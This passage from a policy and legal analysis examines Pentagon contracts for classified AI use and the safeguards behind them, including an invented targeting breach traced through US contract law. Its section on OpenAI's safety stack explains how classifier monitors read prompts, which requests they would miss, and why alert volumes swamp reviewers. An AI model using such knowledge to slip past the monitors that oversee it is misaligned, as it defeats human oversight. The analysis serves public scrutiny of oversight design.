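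OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the department removed it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said some days afterward that the document was not the final version. The newspaper had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked "draft". A Pentagon spokesperson later said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

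The classified-network agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. Outsiders therefore cannot see what, if anything, replaced the phrase. OpenAI confirms in its account that the department asked for it.

Reducing false refusals is a sensible reason to ask for "minimal refusal rates". The public version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for a drone strike, and a model that refused to process every report mentioning a bomb would be useless to an intelligence analyst. But the phrase is not limited to false refusals, so it would also cover refusals that OpenAI considers correct. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, reads it as "likely referring to little or no safeguards on the model".

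How often a model refuses requests doesn't determine how carefully a person reviews its targeting recommendations. But when the developer trains the model to refuse less, the reviewer has more problems to catch.

### What OpenAI's controls could detect or block

OpenAI's main argument is about technical controls rather than the contract wording. It says it keeps controls that make its limits "more enforceable", whereas other developers have relied mainly on usage policies.

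The first control is that the model runs only on cloud servers, never on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a good connection, since a server could identify a vehicle and send the order to attack without involving anyone. Cloud-only deployment also does not prevent the model's use in targeting aids, which can run on servers. Its greater value may be that OpenAI can keep updating its safeguards after delivery, which Anthropic could not do with Claude. OpenAI has not said whether it could shut the model off on a classified cloud without help from the government or the host.

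OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes its classifiers as small models that monitor the large one and may block particular actions. A classifier reads text, so it could recognise a request whose wording reveals its purpose, such as one to trace a named American's movements. An officer's request for a ranked list of warehouses would look ordinary. The approval comes later, probably in another program such as Maven, so the classifier can't detect whether the officer opened the file. It might detect one user asking for 1,000 nominations in an hour, which would at least be a reason to ask questions.

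Even for uses that a classifier can recognise, somebody has to read the alerts. Suppose users enter 10 million prompts, of which 100 break the contract. The classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 permitted prompts. Staff then have about 10,090 alerts to check, fewer than 1 in 100 of which identify a breach.

The people checking them would need security clearances. OpenAI promises cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The phrase has a different meaning here than in the debate on weapons, because nothing OpenAI has published gives its staff a part in approving strikes. These staff could still learn things that no filter would pick up, for instance that a unit approves whatever the model lists. But American secrecy rules could prevent them from telling anyone at OpenAI, which would put them in the same position as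 Google's cleared employees on the Nimbus project. OpenAI has not said how many cleared staff there are or which units they work with.

Little is known about how these arrangements work in practice. When OpenAI announced its agreement, Fortune described the technical controls as systems the company "plans to build". Around the same time, thezvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI's and xAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks and that Claude was still the only one running there. OpenAI does not appear to have since published figures on what its classifiers have flagged or blocked.

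### "Safety theater"

Critics have called these arrangements "safety theater", meaning controls that look protective but would not stop the department from doing anything it wanted. They base their argument on the phrase "all lawful purposes". According to Built In, Anthropic wanted its bans to hold even if the government said a use was legal, while OpenAI's limits do not block uses the law allows. In practice, the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful.

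OpenAI's history partly supports the critics. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, OpenAI's terms banned military use in 2023, but employees have revealed that the Pentagon was using its models anyway through Microsoft, which had licensed the technology. If so, OpenAI's ban did not bind the Pentagon when Microsoft was the supplier.

Khlaaf makes a different criticism in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. She says the 2025 contracts create a conflict of interest by having the companies forecast the dangers of their own products, and she asks for independent assessment. The same objection applies to a safety stack that OpenAI designs, runs and reports on. Khlaaf also objects to companies setting the limits themselves, because decisions about targeting and its safeguards are "ultimately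 state obligations".

OpenAI replies that it does not depend on any single layer of safeguards. It says it retains "full discretion" over the safety stack, will not supply models with the "guardrails off", and could end the contract if the department broke it. It also says the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, it can see much more than Anthropic could. The charge of theater is therefore too harsh for surveillance of Americans, where there is a written ban and some breaches would be recognisable from the prompts. The charge is much fairer for the review of targets, because the contract sets no standard for the classifiers to enforce. Even a flawless monitoring system would classify an officer who approved every building at a glance as compliant.

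### Google's agreement

Reuters reported on 28 April 2026, citing The Information, that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose" (*Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). According to The Next Web, Google confirmed the deal the same day, one day after more than 580 employees had signed a letter asking its chief executive to refuse such terms. The agreement gives the Pentagon access to Gemini models on classified networks through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the models.

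Under the wording quoted by The Next Web, the department "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "(including target selection)" without "appropriate human oversight and control".

The words in brackets are the only published wording in these contracts that mentions target selection. They may mean only that choosing a target is part of what an autonomous weapon does, in which case they would not cover a program that ranks buildings for an officer. Or they may mean that Gemini should not select targets for any weapon unless people exercise appropriate oversight and control. The department would then have to argue that a 20-second glance was appropriate, which is harder than arguing that nobody had broken a ban on autonomous weapons. The grammar favours the first reading, because the brackets come straight after "autonomous weapons".

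The rest of the sentence is weak on either reading. It uses "should not", which is advisory, while OpenAI's contract uses "will not". The exception for human oversight also seems to apply to both halves of the sentence, which would make mass surveillance of Americans acceptable with enough supervision.

Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* also reports that Google has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If OpenAI's claim to full discretion is right, the two companies' deals are nearly opposite on safety settings and filters. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised Google's agreement. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes him as calling the agreement's limits "aspirational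 language with no legal restrictions".

Turner's description fits the published phrases. Google said in a statement that it was proud to join other companies in supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

Google can still decline a project before it starts. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company needs no contract term or access to military logs to do this. But it can do so only when a project has a recognisable purpose, and general access to Gemini on a classified network has no single purpose.

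### xAI and the agreements of May 2026

xAI reached a deal for classified use of its Grok model in February, a few days before OpenAI did. It has not published the wording, and Warren had to ask Hegseth how it differed from later agreements.

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. The department wants the technology to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", which could include targeting. According to Warren, the department disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use".

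Warren asked whether all eight companies had signed the same terms, whether any had received wording that the department refused to offer Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's 1 May terms were the same as its February terms. If they were not, the wording OpenAI published may be out of date. She also asked whether the department uses AI to select targets and how it checks the accuracy of the AI's output. She requested answers by 20 July, but none appears to be public.

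The table compares these terms with Anthropic's. "Unknown" means that neither the parties nor the press have published the relevant wording.

| | Anthropic, before its exclusion | OpenAI | Google | xAI and the other five May signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control wording | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Autonomous weapons only with "appropriate human oversight and control" | Unknown |
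| Target recommendations | Outside the ban if a person approves the attack | Not mentioned; the model may not take decisions reserved for people | "Target selection" mentioned, but perhaps only for autonomous weapons | Unknown |
| What the supplier can see | No prompts | Prompts and outputs, if its classifiers work as described | Unknown | Unknown |
| Control of refusals and filters | Set by Anthropic in training, before delivery | OpenAI claims full discretion; contract section on "mission models" redacted | Google must help adjust them on request | Unknown |
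| Power to suspend | No technical means | Says it could terminate for breach; technical means unknown | No veto over lawful operations; other terms unknown | Unknown |
| Who interprets the limit | Disputed | No arbiter named in the published text; the department writes the policy it refers to | No arbiter reported | Unknown |

The last row may determine how much the others matter. Google or OpenAI could disagree with the department about what counts as "appropriate" oversight or a "lawful" purpose, and during a war the department would act on its own reading while the legal dispute continued.

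### The civilian government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, came close to writing the same principle into its own contracts. It published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) quotes the clause's two most contentious terms. The first would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use contractors' AI for "any lawful" purpose. Under the second, contractors' systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. A use restriction like Anthropic's would have been hard to keep under either term.

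After heavy criticism from industry, GSA removed both. The revised draft of 17 June limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). A supplier could then, in principle, exclude a military or surveillance use by leaving it out of the scope of work.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a class deviation, a policy that applies immediately and lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. Neither she nor the law firm Wiley, in its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, mentions a return of the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals. Wiley says the clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service.

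The clause applies to GSA's purchases, not to the classified deals, which the Pentagon made itself under Hegseth's "any lawful use" order. It is relevant here mainly as an example of the terms the government demands when it wants to examine a supplier's product. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that weakens safety guardrails, and the government can run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time. Prime contractors must apply the same requirements to subcontractors that handle government data.

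Suppliers seem to get no matching right to learn how the government uses the model. The clause uses the term "government usage context" for records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how it works or what it is doing. A log showing that an agency had broken a use restriction would almost certainly be such a record.

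## A breach of a use restriction traced through US contract law

None of the suppliers' published terms would stop an officer from approving a long list of recommended targets at a glance. A supplier could add a term that forbids this, but its effect would depend on American contract law, which treats the government differently from other customers.

### An invented breach

The following case is invented. A developer licenses its language model for $4 million a year to a prime contractor, which builds it into a targeting platform on a classified network. Under the licence, an authorised officer "shall review each AI target nomination individually before approving it." One night the platform nominates 400 buildings. A major selects the whole list, scrolls through it and approves everything within 11 minutes, an average of 1.65 seconds per building. One of the buildings struck the next day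 is a clinic.

The chain of companies is realistic. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that although taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military with other companies' models inside.

### Did the government agree to the term?

The licence binds the prime contractor, but it binds the Department of Defense only if the prime contractor's own contract with the department includes it. If the prime contractor left it out, the major has broken no promise to the developer, and the developer's only claim is against the prime contractor for failing to pass the restriction on.

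How the department bought the platform affects which terms it accepted. According to Washington Technology, when an agency buys AI as an upgrade to software it already uses, the existing licence's terms apply. An agency that orders from the General Services Administration's catalogue inherits the master agreement's terms and generally cannot override them.

An official with authority to commit the government, such as a contracting officer, must also have accepted the term. A sergeant who clicks "I agree" on a login screen lacks that authority. The contract may also rank its clauses. If an "any lawful use" clause ranks above the licence, the department will argue that the major's approval was lawful and that the clause therefore overrides the restriction. It would then have to argue that 1.65 seconds satisfied the duty to verify targets, but it could make that case to its own lawyers long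 before a judge heard it.

"Individually" is also ambiguous. The department could argue that each building had its own line on the screen and that the major glanced at every line. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which here is the developer.

### Finding out about it

The developer doesn't know any of this yet. Its model produced the nominations, but the major approved them in the prime contractor's platform, so the record of the 11 minutes is stored there. Ordinary software audit clauses let a supplier count users and installations, but not read targeting records.

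To look at those records, the developer would need an audit right in its contract with the prime, a matching right in the prime's contract with the department, employees with security clearances, and the department's agreement that those employees have a need to know. The prime could check more easily, but it has an incentive not to because it wants to sell the department more software.

The breach is therefore most likely to surface through a leak or an inquiry into the clinic. Suppose, however, that a cleared engineer notices the mass approval and is legally allowed to report it to a cleared lawyer at the developer.

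### Can a subcontractor make a claim?

The lawyer's first difficulty is that the developer has no contract with the government. The Contract Disputes Act, which governs most disputes over federal purchases, gives rights to the company that holds the federal contract. A subcontractor like the developer usually has to ask that company, the prime contractor, to bring a "pass-through" claim on its behalf. The prime contractor can do this only if it is liable for the developer's loss and is willing to accuse its customer of mishandling targets.

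Avue, another software company, found a possible way around this. The Food and Drug Administration had bought a licence for Avue's software from a reseller, whose federal contract incorporated Avue's end-user terms. Crowell & Moring's *Just Trust Me on This* (2024) reports that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal contract cases, let Avue's claim proceed because the company had made a non-frivolous allegation that those terms were a contract with the government. Avue still had to prove that they were. The developer could try the same argument if the prime contractor had attached the licence to its federal contract.

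### Ordinary contracts and "other transactions"

The developer might also have a direct agreement with the department. The July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were "other transactions", agreements outside the usual purchasing rules that Congress allows for research, prototypes and some production. A slide from ACC (2025), an association of corporate lawyers, lists the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its defence supplement and the Contract Disputes Act among the rules that do not apply to such agreements.

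| | Ordinary procurement contract | "Other transaction" |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Regulations and standard clauses, plus the supplier's licence for commercial software | Negotiation |
| Disputes | A claim to the contracting officer, then an appeal to a board or court | Whatever procedure the parties wrote in, and possibly a suit in the Court of Federal Claims |
| Working during a dispute | Usually compulsory | Only if agreed |
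| Ending the deal at the government's convenience | Standard | Depends on the agreement |

This freedom lets a supplier negotiate a detailed review term and a quick way to enforce it, but a supplier that doesn't negotiate a remedy may not have one. *Other Transactions Are Government Contracts* (Castellano, 2019) argues that parties can sue over these agreements as they can over any other contract. Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim* describes a precedent for this view, in which the court accepted a suit by the company Spectre over an agreement with NASA. Spectre claimed more than $47 million, of which it had paid NASA only $215,000, and the law firm warned that recovering damages was "another matter entirely".

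In *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, McDowell still calls disputes over the performance of these agreements a "jurisdictional black hole". She proposes requiring a clause that entitles the injured party to money, the remedy this court can award.

A direct agreement may not cover the major's platform. Anthropic had a two-year prototype agreement with the department, but Claude reached Maven separately through Palantir. Tillipman explains that a commercial contract between the developer and the integrator may govern that use instead, with different rights and remedies.

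### What the breach is worth in money

If the developer proves its case, damages are usually the difference between its position now and the position it would be in if the government had kept the promise. The developer would have earned the same $4 million if the major had been careful, so its loss on the contract is zero.

The developer could argue that news of the clinic drove away other customers. It would have to prove that those customers left because of the skipped review and not because the company sold targeting software at all. Courts rarely make the government pay for profits lost on other deals.

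A software company that has no contract with the government can still sue it for copyright infringement. The German company Bitmanagement sold the US Navy a 3D-graphics program through a reseller, and the Navy installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers. Bitmanagement sued, and in 2021 the Federal Circuit found the Navy liable because it had not used the agreed software to track and limit the number of users. Bitmanagement had originally sought almost $600 million but received $154,400, based largely on how many people had actually used the program.

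The hypothetical breach fits copyright law less well than the Navy's failure did. That failure concerned copies and users, whereas approving a target hastily involves no more copying than approving it carefully. The developer could argue that its whole permission to run the model depended on individual review. Even if a court agreed, the developer could recover only money under the statute for copyright claims against the government.

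### Why the developer can't make the unit stop

The developer would presumably prefer a court order requiring the unit to review its targets. Courts can generally hear claims against the United States only where Congress has consented, and for broken contracts that consent mostly covers claims for money. Judge Lin granted Anthropic orders because the government had violated the Constitution and statutes, not to enforce a contract term.

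Stopping work in protest is also risky. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope quotes the standard disputes clause, which requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute ends, and says that commercial contracts seldom require a supplier to keep working. A contractor that stops may itself be in breach, and the stoppage goes into the performance record that officials consult before awarding future work. Trope thinks this may explain why Google finished its Project Maven contract despite its employees' protests and only then declined to seek more work.

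Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) distinguishes two versions of the disputes clause. The basic version requires a contractor to keep working during disputes "under" the contract, while Alternate I also covers disputes "related to" it. A government breach for which the contract provides no remedy would normally be only "related to" the contract, so the basic version might let a contractor stop work after a serious breach, but Alternate I would not. The prime has probably written a similar duty to keep working into its contract with the developer.

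Besides, the copy on the classified network would keep running. The developer could withhold the next version or refuse to renew the licence, but neither would change how the unit reviewed tonight's list.

The department can leave much more easily. A standard clause lets it end an ordinary contract for its own convenience. It must then pay for the work done and reasonable closing costs, but not the profit the contractor expected from the remaining years. A contractor can allege bad faith, though this is hard to prove. PubKGroup's *COFC Attempts to “Break the Sisyphean Cycle” of Its Jurisdiction* notes a ruling that contractors of the US aid agency had properly pleaded such a claim over mass terminations.

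A developer that insists on its rights may face a worse outcome than termination, since the department might exclude it as a supply-chain risk. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade groups warned the D.C. Circuit that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

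If the developer refuses to renew unless the platform stops allowing bulk approvals, the department could turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

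*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the powers in Title I of the Act. Priority orders, which are routine, require a company to fill the government's orders first for a product it already sells. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, or allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

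The dispute would depend on whether the model sold without the review term is the same product on different terms or a new product. The government would say the weights are identical. The developer would reply that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone, and that the Act does not clearly let the president order products a company doesn't make. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government, though not decisively. An order to retrain the model to refuse less would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

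Under the regulations, a company may normally reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that put the same review term into every military contract would have a better argument for rejecting an order than one that added the term during a dispute. Since defying a valid order can be a crime, the developer would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* objects that such powers are not meant to force a company to accept terms it has rejected.

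The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. That is harder to show for one language model when several competitors have agreed to supply theirs. A pending House bill would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. In September, Congress extended the Defense Production Act's main powers, which were due to expire on 30 September, only until 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

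### How secrecy can end the suit

Even the claim for money may never reach judgment, because the evidence is a list of targets, which the government may keep secret. The leading case on secrecy in contract disputes began in 1991, when the Navy cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft for its carriers. It declared the builders, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, in default and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies sued for about $1.2 billion, arguing that the government had delayed the work by withholding what it knew about stealth technology.

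No court could test that defence without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they were on the day the companies sued, so the government could not recover its $1.35 billion and the companies could not collect their $1.2 billion.

In the invented case, the department might answer that the major had checked the buildings that afternoon using a secret source. If the answer is plausible and the court cannot examine it, a judge could apply the same rule. The developer would keep its fees but receive no damages, and the unit could go on approving lists in bulk. The Supreme Court's case involved a contractor's defence against the government, so applying the rule to a supplier's claim would be a small extension.

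Suing the prime contractor wouldn't avoid the problem. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the Boeing subsidiary Jeppesen Dataplan by men who said it had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. Both sides were private, but the government intervened to protect its secrets.

### The people in the clinic

The clinic's patients could not enforce the review term, although it might have saved their lives. Outsiders can generally enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let clinics sue drug companies for overcharging them under pricing agreements the companies had with the federal government, even though the agreements existed to give such clinics low prices.

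Suing the government for negligence would probably fail as well. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the United States had linked to chemical weapons. The owner denied the link and sued, but in 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide the case because that would have meant second-guessing a military decision by the president.

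Patients might have a slightly better chance suing a company. PubKGroup reports a Supreme Court ruling that federal law does not block state tort claims when a contractor's own negligence causes the injury. The patients could argue that the prime contractor was negligent in building a button that approves 400 buildings at once, and cite the developer's licence as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. They would still have to show that the button caused the strike, and the same secrecy could end their case.

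### Is procurement the wrong place for these rules?

Tillipman uses problems like these to argue against making military AI policy by contract. The parties to a contract can rewrite it in private, without the public debate that precedes a statute. She notes that public backlash, rather than any formal legal review, led to OpenAI's March amendments, which Sam Altman announced on social media. The contractor's remedy in a dispute may come months or years after the contested use.

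Since the government can switch to a supplier with looser terms, Lawfare argues that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. According to Tillipman, Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and predicted that at least one competitor would offer to do whatever the department wanted.

The argument is persuasive about who should set the minimum standard, but less so as a reason to leave individual review out of contracts while no statute requires it. If the prime contractor had promised such review, its engineers would have had a reason not to build the button. The Lieber Institute wants procurement to influence design early in this way. The department's contract requirements can also spread beyond the military, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observes, although "any lawful use" could spread the same way.

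A written term can matter even if nobody sues. With it, the engineer knows which practice to report, and a congressional committee has a specific question to ask. An officer who has to record a reason for each approval may hesitate before approving the 200th. By accepting the term, the department would also provide some evidence that individual review was feasible, which would make it harder to argue later that the law of armed conflict did not require it.

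### Terms that an auditor could check

Most of the developer's difficulties come from a term that left "review" undefined and depended on a court. The following clauses, also invented, would go into every contract in the chain and take precedence over any general permission to use the model.

1. **Review.** One named officer opens at least one relevant source that the model neither used nor produced, records a reason, and approves or rejects that nomination alone. The platform has no function for approving several at once.
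2. **Logs.** For every nomination, the platform records the model version, the sources opened and their dates, the time spent, the decision and the officer. Nobody in the unit or at the supplier can alter the entries.
3. **Auditor.** A cleared auditor, whom neither the department nor the supplier can dismiss alone, samples the logs each month and runs planted-error tests. The auditor reports to the department, the supplier and the congressional defence committees whether each unit met the standard, without naming targets.
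4. **Suspension.** If a unit fails, the platform stops sending it new nominations until it passes a retest. Its maps, messages and manual targeting tools keep working. A commander may override the suspension for 72 hours to protect troops under attack, and must report the reason to the auditor.
5. **Remedy.** The supplier may enforce these clauses directly against the department. The auditor's finding is conclusive proof of a breach, for which the department pays a fixed sum agreed in advance.

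Meeting the definition for 400 nominations, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours of officers' time, so seven officers would each need to work a long shift to clear the major's list. The audit would take much less time, because software can count the approvals made without opening a source, and the auditor has to read only a sample of the written reasons. If one approval in ten has a meaningless reason, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

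The fixed sum removes the need to prove a loss, though a court could refuse to enforce an amount that looked like a penalty. If the auditor's finding is conclusive, a judge would not need to see the targets, which reduces the risk of a *General Dynamics* outcome. The government could still claim that the finding itself was secret.

Giving the suspension power to the auditor also answers the objection to a supplier's veto, because the company could not switch anything off. President Trump's June memorandum might still be an obstacle, since the department could call the suspension indirect interference by a company. Limiting the suspension to new nominations weakens that argument.

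Such clauses would be easiest to include in an "other transaction", because the parties can negotiate every term. A fully negotiated procurement contract also allows them, but Washington Technology notes that agencies often avoid that route for AI because it is slow. Either way, the department has to agree to the clauses, and it probably won't while its policy is to demand "any lawful use", unless Congress makes auditable review a condition of funding.
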